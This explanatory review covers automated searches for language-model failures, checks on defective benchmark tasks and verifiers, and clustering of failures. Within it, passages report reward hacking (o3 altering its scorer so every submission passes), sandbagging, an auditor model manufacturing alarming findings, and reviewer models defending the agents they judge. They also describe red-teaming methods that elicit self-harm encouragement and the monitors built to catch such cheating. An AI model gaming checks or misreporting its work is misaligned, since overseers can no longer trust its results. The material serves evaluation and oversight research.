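Llama-3.1-8B's error rate over the five benchmarks averaged 80% on ProbeLLM's questions, compared with 50% on AutoDetect's and 41% on PAIR's. The comparison is loose, and Huang and colleagues present it only as a reference point because the methods have different aims. They wrote their own versions of AutoDetect and PAIR, and limited AutoDetect to three rounds and PAIR to three rewrites. Their version of PAIR also rewrites a question only if the target has just answered it badly, and stops once the target answers well, which is when an attacker would try again.

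### Searching by topic, by novelty and by similarity

ProbeLLM chooses among individual questions, whereas *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) searches over short descriptions of whole question sets, such as "timeline of the Industrial Revolution". In each round, GPT-4 proposes five descriptions, and the system drops any topic whose Wikipedia article has had fewer than 500,000 views. GPT-4 then uses the relevant articles to write 50 questions for each remaining description, and the target model answers them without seeing the articles. The system adds each description and the target's accuracy to a running list, which GPT-4 reads before proposing harder topics in the next round. Eight rounds cost about $15.

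At the end, AutoBencher picks the description with the highest value of

J = novelty + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × separability

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model tested, and separability is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean. Novelty is high when the models' ranking on the new questions differs from the ranking their results on older benchmarks would predict. Novelty is the closest of the three to a test for blind spots, since a topic can score high on difficulty by being hard for every model. Gemini Pro, for example, ranked sixth on average on existing economics tests but sixteenth on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford.

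The AutoBencher experiments, unlike ProbeLLM's, include a run without feedback, and the comparison shows that seeing earlier accuracies helped GPT-4 find harder topics. Without them, the best model's error rate on the resulting questions was 26% in history, 21% in economics and 14% in science. With them, it was 44%, 32% and 48%.

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) selects tasks for novelty rather than for failure. One model, called the scientist, receives a random sample of earlier tasks and writes a new type of task as Python code, with instructions and a scoring method. The system finds the most similar tasks in its archive and prompts the scientist to judge whether the new one is "interestingly new" compared with them. If it is, the target model attempts the task several times, and the archive records whether it consistently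 succeeds or fails.

With GPT-4o as both scientist and target, 5,000 attempts produced 1,330 distinct tasks at about 10 cents each. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues. But when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one and replace "dog" with "cat", it didn't make the replacement. About a fifth of the proposals were still new at the end of the run, whereas the VisionPsy-Nano catalogue stopped growing early in its run. A search for novelty is less likely to get stuck, but it uses many of its attempts on tasks that the target can do.

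Song and colleagues take the opposite approach and look for new errors close to old ones. They call the method stochastic error ascent, and each step works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes 25 multiple-choice questions about each of 40 Wikipedia paragraphs, and the target answers them.
2. If the target gets more than half of the questions on a paragraph wrong, that paragraph becomes a "source error".
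3. The system finds the 50 paragraphs most similar to each source error, first by comparing article summaries and then by comparing paragraphs within the closest articles.
4. It draws 40 of these at random as the next batch.

The system also records which source error led it to each paragraph. If the paragraphs found through a source error have an average error rate below 50%, the system stops searching around that source. Without this pruning, the search found fewer errors. When the researchers picked every batch at random, the overall error rate barely rose over 20 steps, so similarity to past errors helps predict new ones.

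Song and colleagues report that, given the same budget, their method finds 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, at one 599th of the cost per error. These comparisons need more care because the researchers count failed tasks for Automated Capability Discovery but source errors for their own method. A task such as editing a sentence in three steps is hardly the same unit as a paragraph of facts.

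The cost figures again seem to change the unit, this time from source errors to wrong answers. A run of 20,000 questions cost about $43 on average and found about 267 source errors, or 16 cents each, but the reported cost of 0.6 cents fits the cost per wrong answer. At 16 cents, a source error would be about 22 times cheaper to find than a failed task, which cost $3.60. The comparison with AutoBencher is fairer because both methods supplied the same number of questions. The targets answered 38% of the questions from stochastic error ascent incorrectly, compared with 30% of those from AutoBencher.

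### Training a model to ask the questions

All these systems tell a general-purpose model about earlier results and have it write the questions. *Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the question writer. Its system, AuditDM, looks for weaknesses in models that answer questions about images, using a small vision-language model, Gemma3-4B, as the auditor. Given an image, the auditor can write a difficult question about it, describe a new image for an image generator to produce, or give instructions for editing the original.

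The target and a group of other models then answer the same question. The auditor earns a reward of 1 if the target's answer differs in meaning from the answer on which the others agree, and 0 otherwise. Training compares each reward s with the others in its group:

advantage = (s − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight questions expose a disagreement, those two get an advantage of about 1.73 and the other six get −0.58, so the auditor becomes more likely to write questions like the successful ones. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the auditor learns nothing from them.

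The consensus of the other models serves as the reference answer, so nobody has to label the new questions. This assumes that a question is answerable if the other models agree on it, and that the target is rarely right when all the others are wrong.

Liu and colleagues tested the trained auditor on PaliGemma2-3B with 20,000 attempts. They checked PaliGemma2-3B's answers against those of two stronger models, and people settled any disagreements between those two. The trained auditor exposed a real error in 91.1% of attempts, compared with 21.4% for an untrained auditor that relied on instructions alone. The trained auditor needs only one pass to produce a question and doesn't use a tree or list of past results.

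The reward includes no bonus for variety, so an auditor could in principle earn it by repeating one method that reliably works. But Liu and colleagues report more than 20 types of failure. They also found that the 28-billion-parameter version of PaliGemma2 did worse than the 3-billion-parameter version at counting and recognising colours in the challenging cases.

### Finding behaviour that rarely appears

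Some failures depend on chance as well as on the question. A chatbot may answer a message safely hundreds of times and then encourage self-harm. A developer could find such a reply by repeatedly sampling answers to the same message, but this is slow.

*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) speeds up the search by changing how the target's answers are sampled. It builds on BLOOM, an auditing tool that starts from a short description of a behaviour. An auditor model works out what the behaviour involves, invents scenarios in which it might appear, holds a conversation with the target in each one, and scores the transcripts from 0 to 10. WILT adds repeated attempts at each scenario, with the auditor revising its strategy based on earlier scores, and also reweights the target's choice of words.

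A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. WILT computes two such lists from the same target. One is the target's normal list, p. The other, q, is what the target would produce if an instruction told it to show the behaviour and its reply already began with a fitting phrase. The system then draws the next token from a combination:

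score = log p + β log q

This is the same as multiplying p by q^β and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. When β is zero, the target behaves normally.

One of the behaviours in the experiments was harmless: bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations. Suppose the target is explaining why a program crashed, and its next word could be "bugs", "gremlins" or "goblins":

| Next word | Normal target | Target told to mention goblins | Combined, β = 1 | Combined, β = 2 |
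|---|---|---|---|---|
| bugs | 90% | 10% | 71% | 38% |
| gremlins | 8% | 30% | 19% | 31% |
| goblins | 2% | 60% | 10% | 31% |

The method favours tokens that are plausible for the normal target and also fit the behaviour. It removes any token whose probability under the normal target is below a set floor. If the floor were 3%, "goblins" would be removed however likely the instruction made it.

In tests for self-harm encouragement by the small model Qwen3.5-4B, ordinary BLOOM averaged 51% of the maximum score, even when it kept the best of eight attempts per scenario. Revising the auditor's strategy raised this to 66%, reweighting alone raised it to 99.5%, and the two together raised it to 100%. The replies were at least as probable under the normal target as those from ordinary BLOOM. Across four small models and eight behaviours, the full method beat ordinary BLOOM in 30 of 32 combinations.

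Skapars and Manino also found that matching the score of one reweighted sample took between 11 and 898 ordinary samples, with a median of 48.5. Ordinary sampling did eventually match the score, which suggests that the reweighting brings out behaviour the target can produce by itself. The method needs the target's token probabilities, which developers have for their own models but outside testers often lack.

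### What a high error rate measures

The error rate from any of these searches depends on which questions the search chose. Suppose a target fails half of all questions about leap years and 1% of all other questions. A search that asks this target 100 questions will find an error rate of about 40% if 80 of them are about leap years, but only about 11% if 20 are.

The experiments show how large this effect can be. Training AuditDM's auditor more than quadrupled its success rate while the target stayed fixed. In ProbeLLM, changing the model that writes the questions also changed the results. These are average error rates over four of the benchmarks:

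| Target | Questions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Questions by Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% | 56% |
| Ministral 8B | 55% | 61% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 20% of the questions that Claude generated from MBPP and 71% of those that Llama 3.3 generated. Llama is the older and weaker of the two generators, so this result doesn't fit Huang and colleagues' conclusion that stronger generators expose more severe failures. The gap may instead exist because Llama made more mistakes in its reference answers.

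A search can achieve a high failure rate without finding weaknesses particular to its target. Song and colleagues used their method to assemble a question set for each of seven models, then tested every model on all seven sets. GPT-4o mini did best on its own set, answering 60% of the questions correctly, compared with 45% on the set for Llama-3.3-70B. Only DeepSeek-V3 did worst on its own set. Much of what the method found was probably obscure material that many models get wrong.

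Rates are more useful for comparing models that have gone through the same search. AutoDetect's ranking of models correlated at 0.95 with their ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. But such rankings can also change with the method. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest error rate of the four models on Claude's questions and tied for the second highest on Llama's. Under ordinary BLOOM, Qwen3.5-4B looked more than 30 points safer than Llama-3.2-3B on encouraging self-harm, giving dangerous medical advice and reinforcing delusions, but under WILT the two were equally unsafe.

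WILT's scores are not frequencies either. In Qwen3.5-4B, ordinary BLOOM trailed the reweighted samples by similar margins on political bias and self-harm encouragement, but it needed 63 samples to match them on political bias and 898 on self-harm.

### What a search cannot reach

A search can only find failures on questions that its generator can write. While building AutoBencher, Li and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to propose well-known topics and that the difficulty of its questions depended on its own ability. Giving GPT-4 articles or Python tools that the target lacks lets it write harder questions, including ones that require facts it cannot recall or calculations it cannot do unaided. This matters most when testing the strongest models, because no stronger model exists to write the questions.

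An outside source of questions also limits what the search can find. Stochastic error ascent covers only what is in Wikipedia, and its first 40 paragraphs influence where it searches next, so it may never reach a weakness in an area unlike any of the target's early errors. Song and colleagues tried to extend the search by training a small model to predict which questions the target would fail, but the predictions were less than 70% accurate. Skapars and Manino acknowledge a similar limit in BLOOM-WILT, where a scenario that the auditor cannot generate "goes unaudited".

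The verifier also limits which failures can be found. ProbeLLM asks only questions with definite answers, which makes its checks more reliable but excludes failures that are a matter of judgement, such as poor advice and clumsy writing. In Automated Capability Discovery, the automatic judge agreed less often with people on very difficult tasks, which might well be where undiscovered weaknesses lie. AuditDM rewards its auditor when the target disagrees with the other models, so it cannot reward finding an error that they all share. Such errors are likely because the comparison models come from the same two families as the targets.

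A verifier that rejects correct answers can also misdirect the search, because every adaptive method searches more where failures seem to have appeared. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), human reviewers confirmed only 19 of the 312 failures that an automated check had flagged. That study did not use the flags to choose new prompts, but a search that did would have directed most of its follow-up questions at the verifier's mistakes.

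## Checking that a failure is the model's and not the test's

When a verifier rejects an answer, either the target model or the test may be wrong. The simplest defect in a test is a wrong reference answer. In the sentiment data that d'Eon and colleagues examined, for example, some star ratings contradicted the reviews they labeled. A developer who trusted those ratings would try to fix a model that had answered correctly.

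Tests for agents can go wrong in more ways because they have more parts. A task usually consists of an instruction, a working environment, a reference solution and a checker, which is a script that inspects what the agent produced. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two mismatches between these parts in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. In one task, the instruction named a file of heart recordings, but the reference solution read a different file. In another, the instruction specified a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as letters and symbols. The checker searched the list for the drug name "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instruction would fail.

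An instruction can also be ambiguous or leave out something the agent needs. If it asks for a table of comma-separated values, an agent may reasonably put a space after each comma, and a checker that compares files character by character will reject the result. The environment may be broken, for example if the task requires a download and the container has no network connection. If a language model grades the answer, it may misread a correct answer or reject an unusual but valid method.

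Some test defects let a wrong output pass instead of failing a correct one. They hide the model's blind spots, and a developer who looks only at failures will never notice these defects.

### Why a search collects bad tests

Even a fairly good judge can produce mostly false findings. Suppose a target answers 2,000 questions and gets 5% of them wrong. The judge catches 90% of the wrong answers but also rejects 5% of the correct ones. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 wrong answers and 95 of the 1,900 correct ones, and only 49% of the flagged failures are real. In general,

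share of flags that are real = e·c / (e·c + (1 − e)·r)

where e is the target's error rate, c is the share of wrong answers the judge catches, and r is the share of correct answers it rejects.

Raising c hardly helps here, since even a judge that caught every wrong answer would be right about only 51% of its flags. Cutting the original judge's r from 5% to 1% would raise the figure to 83%. The target's error rate matters just as much. The original judge would be right about 89% of its flags for a target that gets 30% of questions wrong, but only 15% for one that gets 1% wrong. As models improve, developers therefore need more accurate judges to keep their findings equally reliable.

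How much a second judge helps depends on whether it repeats the first judge's mistakes. If it is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, it will confirm 81 of the 90 real failures and only about five of the 95 false ones, so 94% of the confirmed failures will be real. But if 80 of the false ones come from wrong reference answers and the second judge relies on the same references, it will mark those 80 answers wrong again, and the share of real failures will stay at about 50%.

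A search raises the share of defective tests because it selects tests that the target fails. ProbeAgent, for example, starts from benchmark tasks that the target has already failed once. This avoids spending effort on tasks the target can do, but it also keeps every impossible task. If 50 of 1,000 tasks are impossible and the target fails 10% of the other 950, it will fail 145 tasks, of which about a third are impossible. The search may then write variations on the impossible tasks and copy the defect into each one.

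Training the searcher can add another source of false findings. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. When they rewarded it first for findings that looked concerning, and then for identifying behaviours they had planted, it learned to exploit the reward by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same target worked better, but they still had to include targets with nothing planted in them to keep false positives low. These targets made up half of the training in their best set-up.

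Defective tests appear to account for a noticeable share of failures on benchmarks. NVIDIA's AutoFA, an open-source toolkit for analysing why models fail, traced 11% of failures on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, to incorrect reference answers. Across four visual benchmarks, it attributed 8% of failures to defects in the task or the grader. Both figures come from Barlark's *AutoFA Asks Why Models Fail. Several Answers Involve Studying for the Test* (2026), an AI-written article that summarises NVIDIA's post.

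The share of failures caused by wrong reference answers depends on how good the model is. If a model fails 20% of questions and 11% of those failures come from wrong reference answers, then those answers cause failures on 2.2% of all questions. If a later model failed only 5% of the questions, including the same 2.2%, wrong reference answers would cause 44% of its failures.

### ProbeAgent's admission test

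ProbeAgent tries to remove defective tasks before testing the target on them. Its builder, a language model, creates a new task from a benchmark task by changing the setting but keeping the question and required outcome. The new task must pass three checks.

The system first runs the reference solution, which must pass, and then an agent that does nothing, which must fail. With g for the checker's verdict (1 for a pass), π* for the reference solution and nop for doing nothing, Huang and colleagues write this as

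λ_exec = 1 if g(π*) = 1 and g(nop) = 0, and λ_exec = 0 otherwise.

The system next reads the checker's source code, looking for tests that it cannot inspect or that depend on something outside the task. Finally, a separate agent, which can only read files, compares the instruction with the environment and the checker. It looks for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions, and must support its verdict with evidence from the instruction and the checker. If the agent rejects a task, the builder may try again, for up to five rounds or 30 minutes.

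Over 1,451 build rounds, execution led to 349 rejections. The reviewer rejected another 638 rounds that had passed the execution check, which leaves 464, or just under a third of the total. Reading the source code produced no recorded rejections of its own. The reviewer often found several defects in the same round:

| Defect | Rounds | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut earns a pass without the intended work | 565 | False pass |
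| The checker does not test the requested outcome | 323 | Either |
| The checker enforces an unstated requirement | 255 | False failure |
| The instruction omits a rule needed for the task | 220 | False failure |
| The instruction is impossible to follow as written | 92 | False failure |
| The task describes something that the environment lacks | 81 | False failure |
| The reviewer cannot see some of the checker's tests | 59 | Unknown |
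| The environment reveals the solution | 51 | False pass |

The last column is inferred from the type of defect, because Huang and colleagues counted the defects but not their effects. The reviewer examined at most the 1,102 rounds that had passed the execution check, so it found a shortcut in at least half of the rounds it examined.

Execution alone misses these defects. Suppose an agent has to add up a column of sales figures and save the total in a report, but the checker tests only whether the report exists. The reference solution passes and an agent that does nothing fails, as required. But an agent could also pass by saving an empty file, and the execution check misses this because neither of its two runs involves an empty file.

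Running the reference solution also misses unstated requirements, because the builder wrote the solution to satisfy the checker. If the checker accepts only totals with two decimal places but the instruction doesn't mention decimals, the reference solution will still pass, but another agent has only the instruction. The run therefore proves that a passing output exists, but not that the agent could work out what it should look like.

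A task can also be consistent but not match the original question. In one case, the builder started from a question about which scientist first predicted thinking machines and produced an unrelated code-editing task. This task could have passed the execution check if its checker and reference solution matched, so ProbeAgent separately checks that the new task keeps the original question. Huang and colleagues also compared expected answers automatically and found that 2.2% of 222 new tasks had an answer that differed from the original's.

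The reviewer uses the same model as the builder, GPT-5.6-sol, so both may treat the same unclear instructions as clear. Huang and colleagues do not report how many of the reviewer's 638 rejections were justified. An unjustified rejection does less harm than a missed defect, because it leads to another build round, while a missed defect can appear in the results as a weakness of the target. But if the reviewer wrongly rejects one kind of task more often than others, the search will test the target less thoroughly on that kind.

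The researchers examined 20 randomly chosen environments by hand and found that six still had defects. One had a wrong expected value, and the other five had ambiguities in the required output format, such as a checker requiring an order of fields that the instruction did not mention. Because the sample was small, the true share of defective environments could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

Of 940 recorded failures, 95.0% were classified as substantive, 3.1% as problems with the harness (the software that runs the agent), and 1.9% as formatting problems. This looks more reassuring than the previous result, but the two are compatible, since an agent can fail for an unrelated reason in an environment with an ambiguous format. The classification has no category for wrong expected values, so if a correct agent failed because of one, the failure would probably be classified as substantive.

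Huang and colleagues also looked at nine environments that every tested agent had failed. The reference solution still passed in all nine, so the tasks were possible. However, an instruction could be missing a rule, which would make every agent fail without affecting the reference solution.

Such defects can look convincingly like a model's blind spot. A judge's random errors are spread over many kinds of question, but a checker with a hidden rule rejects different agents for the same reason every time. One of ProbeAgent's descriptions, supported by 11 failures from two models, concerns submissions that the checker rejected because the agent had left or changed files outside a permitted area. The agents were careless if the instructions defined that area, but otherwise the fault is in the checker. Repeating the test on related tasks would not settle the question if those tasks had the same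 hidden rule.

### Comparing the parts of a task

Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, a tool for finding defects in existing benchmarks. It gives a language model a task's instruction, reference solution, checker and environment settings in a single prompt. The model works out from the instruction what the agent has to produce, then checks whether the reference solution produces it and whether the checker tests for it. It also looks for gaps and contradictions in the instruction and for environment problems such as wrong file paths or missing software. Finally, it merges findings that a single fix would resolve. Ordinary scripts run some further checks.

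Reviewers who look at one part at a time can easily miss these mismatches. The Foscarnet checker, for example, would be sensible if the instruction asked for drug names. Tu and colleagues suggest that benchmark authors become fixed on their own solution and leave their choices out of the instruction because they assume those choices are obvious. BenchGuard therefore assigns a defect to the instruction when it could belong to either the instruction or the reference solution.

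BenchGuard found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's authors later confirmed. The benchmark had already gone through several rounds of checking, which included nine subject experts. As the auditing model, Claude Opus 4.6 found 10 of the 12 defects without seeing agents' attempts at the tasks, and 11 when it also had the agents' programs and logs. An attempt can reveal, for instance, that a checker rejects correct results listed in a different order. On a second benchmark, BIXBench, this extra evidence helped some models but not others.

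BIXBench gave a more independent test because experts had already reviewed 50 of its bioinformatics tasks and revised 17. Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 issues. Five models together identified exactly the same cause as the experts for 20 of the 24, or 83.3%. The 12 confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench can't be used to estimate what share of defects BenchGuard finds, because BenchGuard itself found those 12 and nobody knows how many it missed.

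Auditing the 50 tasks with all five models cost less than $15. The amount of work needed to check the findings by hand is harder to predict, because the researchers did not establish how many of BenchGuard's other reports were false. A report that matches none of the experts' revisions may be a false alarm or a defect the experts missed. BenchGuard gives each report a confidence score and drops those below 0.3, but Tu and colleagues warn that the scores are not calibrated probabilities and that an expert still has to judge the reports.

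### Investigating individual failures

Checking a task in advance cannot catch every problem, since some, such as an unexpected solution or an unreliable test, may appear only during a run. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang therefore investigate each failure afterwards to decide whether the agent or the task caused it. They had people label failures on a software engineering benchmark, then built AutoTriage, which uses a language model to do the same. With full access, the model can run the code and tests and read the error logs.

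Hu and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two annotators would get by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The human annotators reached a κ of 0.929. The best version of AutoTriage, GPT-5.2 Codex with full access, reached 0.833 with the human labels. If there were only two verdicts and they were equally common, these figures would mean agreement on about 96% and 92% of failures.

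Hu and colleagues tested three models, each with the text alone, with read-only access and with full access. Running code helped some models more than others. The weaker models consistently made the same kind of mistake. They attributed the agent's failures to the task and produced plausible defences of the agent instead of finding the cause.

In a search for blind spots, this bias would remove real failures from the results. The failures that remained might be very reliable, but developers would not see the weaknesses the judge had explained away. A team that measured only the precision of its findings could easily mistake this for an improvement. To notice the loss, it would also have to check a sample of the failures the judge had dismissed.

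METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a similar problem when it investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents in the Hugging Face incident. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, far more than a small team could read, so METR spent roughly $400,000 on having AI models analyse them. It warned that one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing.

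In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) responded to this warning by testing AI reviewers on logs that people had already labelled. The logs, from an earlier METR collection, recorded AI agents working on research and software tasks. Some agents had cheated to get a better score, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI's o3, for example, altered the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass. Other agents had hidden what they could do, which is called sandbagging. The reviewers included GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

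A reviewer can catch more misbehaviour if it flags logs on weaker evidence, but it will also flag more innocent ones. When the strongest reviewers were set to wrongly flag 5% of innocent logs, they caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging figure may not carry over to ordinary use, because researchers usually produce sandbagging cases by instructing a model to sabotage its work and then editing the instruction out of its recorded reasoning.

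A false-alarm rate of 5% can overwhelm the people who check the flags. According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, the auditors raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of flags were correct. An AI auditor that flags 98% of logs with misbehaviour and 5% of logs without it would produce this ratio if about 3.3% of all logs contained misbehaviour. If only 1% did, about 17% of its flags would be correct.

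Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are not yet suitable when it is essential to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate can correct for false alarms even though nobody knows which flags are false. With f for the share of answers or logs that the judge flags, and the other symbols as before,

e = (f − r) / (c − r).

In the earlier example, the judge flagged 185 of 2,000 answers, or 9.25%, which gives (9.25 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 5%, the true error rate. The correction needs an accurate value of r, which usually means having people check a sample. If they estimated r as 4% instead of 5%, the estimated error rate would rise to 6.1%. The formula also does not help a developer who needs to read real failures to find what they have in common.

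An honest failure may be easier to mistake for cheating than an honest success, so a test set made up mostly of honest successes could understate how often a monitor raises false alarms. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) therefore counts false alarms on failures and successes separately. It reports that more capable monitors are better at telling cheating from honest failure, with capability measured by how often each model could do the task itself. Gemini succeeded in nine of ten attempts, a model with 8 billion parameters in two, and one with 3 billion in none. A monitor that cannot do the task may have to rely on whether the work looks right.

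Checking that a judge is consistent is a poor substitute for this kind of test. Huang and colleagues had model judges mark reference solutions 225 times in 72 environments, and the scores for the same solution never varied. This rules out random variation on those solutions, but a judge that always made the same mistake would also give consistent scores. Reference solutions are probably also easier to mark than an agent's half-finished or unusual work.

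### What each source of truth can get wrong

Every check depends on something assumed to be true. Running code gives an exact, repeatable verdict, so it is the best option for arithmetic, programs and files. But the code tests only what its author wrote down. The Foscarnet checker gave the same wrong verdict every time, and a checker that tests too little will accept bad work just as consistently. Huang and colleagues cite *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan et al., 2024), an audit of a popular programming benchmark, which attributed about 33% of passing solutions to leaked answers and 31% to weak tests.

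Retrieved documents can settle factual questions that code cannot. Errors often arise in turning a passage into a question. "How many members did the committee have?" is clear to someone who has just read about a particular committee, but the target model does not see the article. Documents also go out of date. If the source is a copy of Wikipedia from before an election, a target with more recent knowledge may correctly name the new president and be marked wrong. A second search can find a newer source, but if several websites copied the same error, they will appear to confirm it.

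Liu and colleagues used agreement among a group of models as the standard for training AuditDM's question writer. This works well when the group is clearly more accurate than the target. If the group and the target are equally accurate, only half of their disagreements on yes-or-no questions will be the target's mistakes. This is true even if they tend to make the same mistakes, because equal accuracy means that the target is wrong alone exactly as often as the group is. If the target is more accurate, it will be right in most disagreements, so agreement is least useful for testing the best models.

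Experts can judge whether an instruction is reasonable, whether an unusual method is valid and whether a mistake would matter in practice. But they are expensive and sometimes miss defects, as the 12 confirmed in ScienceAgentBench show. They are most useful for checking samples of both the failures an automatic judge accepted and those it dismissed. It helps if two experts answer the question independently before seeing the reference answer. If they read it differently, the question is probably ambiguous, and the target's answer may be one of several that a careful person could give.

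## Grouping failures and describing what they share

A search can easily produce several hundred failures, and developers need to know which ones require the same fix. Discovery systems therefore group the failures and describe what each group has in common.

The simplest method is to compute an embedding of each question and cluster the questions that lie close together. This mostly sorts them by subject, because questions on the same subject use similar words. Suppose a target model gives four wrong answers:

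| Question | Right answer | Target's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A straight 30-metre fence has a post every 3 metres, including both ends. How many posts does it have? | 11 | 10 | Off by one |
| How much do 30 metres of fence cost at $12 a metre? | $360 | $340 | Wrong multiplication |
| How many pages of a book do you read from page 12 to page 30, including both? | 19 | 18 | Off by one |
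| How much do 24 books cost at $13 each? | $312 | $302 | Wrong multiplication |

Clustering by text would probably put the fence questions in one group and the book questions in another. A developer might then collect more questions about fences, although the target's errors have nothing to do with fences. Grouping by error would instead put the questions about posts and pages in one group and the two questions about prices in another.

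### Adding the error to the embedding

ProbeLLM tries to group failures by error as well as subject. GPT-5.2 compares the target's answer with the reference answer and writes a description of the mismatch. The system attaches this description to the question and embeds the two as one text:

z(x) = emb(x ∥ error(x))

Here x is the question, error(x) is the description, and ∥ joins them. The descriptions for the posts and the pages would both mention an off-by-one count, which brings those two failures closer together.

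The text still includes the question, so the question's subject still affects the grouping. Huang and colleagues identify one cluster of GPT-5.2's failures only as "Hyperfine Splitting in EPR Spectroscopy", a specialised topic in the study of molecules. A developer can learn from this name which questions to look at, but not what GPT-5.2 gets wrong in them.

ProbeLLM then runs HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds regions where many points lie close together. Users don't have to choose the number of clusters in advance, and the algorithm leaves isolated points out as noise.

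To describe a cluster, a language model first reads a few failures (for example, three) from its centre. It then reads failures from the edge of the cluster, each paired with the most similar question that the target answered correctly. The correct answers show where the failure stops. Suppose the target miscounts the pages from 12 to 30 and from 45 to 60, but correctly counts those from 1 to 30. A model that saw only the failures might write that the target cannot count pages. The correct answer narrows the description to ranges that start above 1.

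Comparing a question the tested model failed with one it answered correctly works best when the two are nearly identical. ProbeLLM's Micro tree helps because it generates close variants of earlier questions. For clusters below a set size, however, the language model that writes the descriptions receives all the failures and no successes, so the descriptions based on the fewest failures also lack this comparison.

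Five annotators with a computer science background tested the clusters by picking the odd one out of five failures, four from one cluster and one from another. They succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. They also rated the descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. The odd-one-out test shows that the clusters are coherent, but not whether the failures in them share a cause, because an annotator could pass it by noticing that four questions were about chemistry and one about history.

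### What the number of clusters measures

ProbeLLM leaves many failures ungrouped. Across five target models, HDBSCAN marked between 32% and 51% of the failures as noise. Some of these may be one-off errors, and others may belong to real failure modes with too few examples to form a cluster.

The share was lower than for the two older methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 37% for ProbeLLM, 61% for AutoDetect and 77% for PAIR. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of cleaner discoveries. But ProbeLLM deliberately generates variants of questions that the target has failed, which form dense clusters. A search that repeated one failed question in ten wordings would also have very little noise.

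Huang and colleagues also found that models with higher error rates had more clusters, with a correlation of 0.864 across the 12 targets. They conclude that the number of clusters is a meaningful sign of how varied a model's failures are. A simpler explanation is that more failures make more clusters. Every model answered 500 questions, so a higher error rate meant more failures to cluster. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 10 clusters from 209 failures and Llama-3.1-8B had 19 clusters from 400 failures, which is about one cluster for every 21 failures in both cases.

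The number of failures doesn't fully explain the number of clusters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 293 failures in 11 clusters, and Ministral 14B had 325 in 18, so Ministral's failures may have been more varied. The researchers could check this by drawing the same number of failures from each model before clustering.

The clusters also depend on HDBSCAN's settings. Huang and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings on four target models and looked at pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination. On average, such a pair shared a cluster under 55% to 82% of the combinations, depending on the model. The researchers call this stable, but for the model with the lowest figure, almost half of the combinations separated a typical pair or left at least one of the two failures unclustered.

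### Comparing the causes of agent failures

ProbeAgent goes further in separating the cause of a failure from its subject. For each failed run, GPT-5.6-sol writes a summary and an explanation. The explanation covers what the agent did wrong or left out, when this happened, what triggered it and what the agent should have done. ProbeAgent embeds this text without the original task, so a failed spreadsheet analysis and a failed database query can have similar embeddings if both agents stopped before saving the result.

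All these texts describe agent failures, so their embeddings are similar even when the failures differ. ProbeAgent corrects for this by subtracting the average embedding from each text's embedding. Huang and colleagues tested the correction on 12 failures they had sorted by hand into three failure modes. It widened the gap between the average similarity within a mode and the average similarity between modes from 0.048 to 0.162.

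ProbeAgent then decides which pairs of failures share a cause. It automatically accepts pairs whose similarity is above an upper cut-off and rejects those below a lower one. GPT-5.6-sol judges the pairs in between by comparing the failures' explanations, triggers and corrections. ProbeAgent sets the cut-offs from a sample of pairs that GPT-5.6-sol has already judged, so that at least 90% of the sampled pairs above the upper cut-off share a cause and at least 98% of those below the lower one do not. To save money, GPT-5.6-sol judges an in-between pair only if one failure is among the 15 nearest neighbours of the other.

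### Chains of similar failures

Linking similar pairs can produce groups whose members have little in common, a problem known as chaining. Suppose an agent fails in four runs. In run A it never saves its report, in B it saves the report in the wrong folder, in C it overwrites another file in the wrong folder, and in D it deletes a file it should have kept. Each failure resembles the next, so the links join all four into one group, even though A and D need different repairs.

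ProbeAgent therefore also checks each group K as a whole:

d_in(K) − d_out(K) ≥ μ

Here d_in is the average similarity over all pairs of failures in the group, d_out is the highest similarity between any failure in the group and any failure outside it, and μ is a margin, set at 0.02 in the main analysis.

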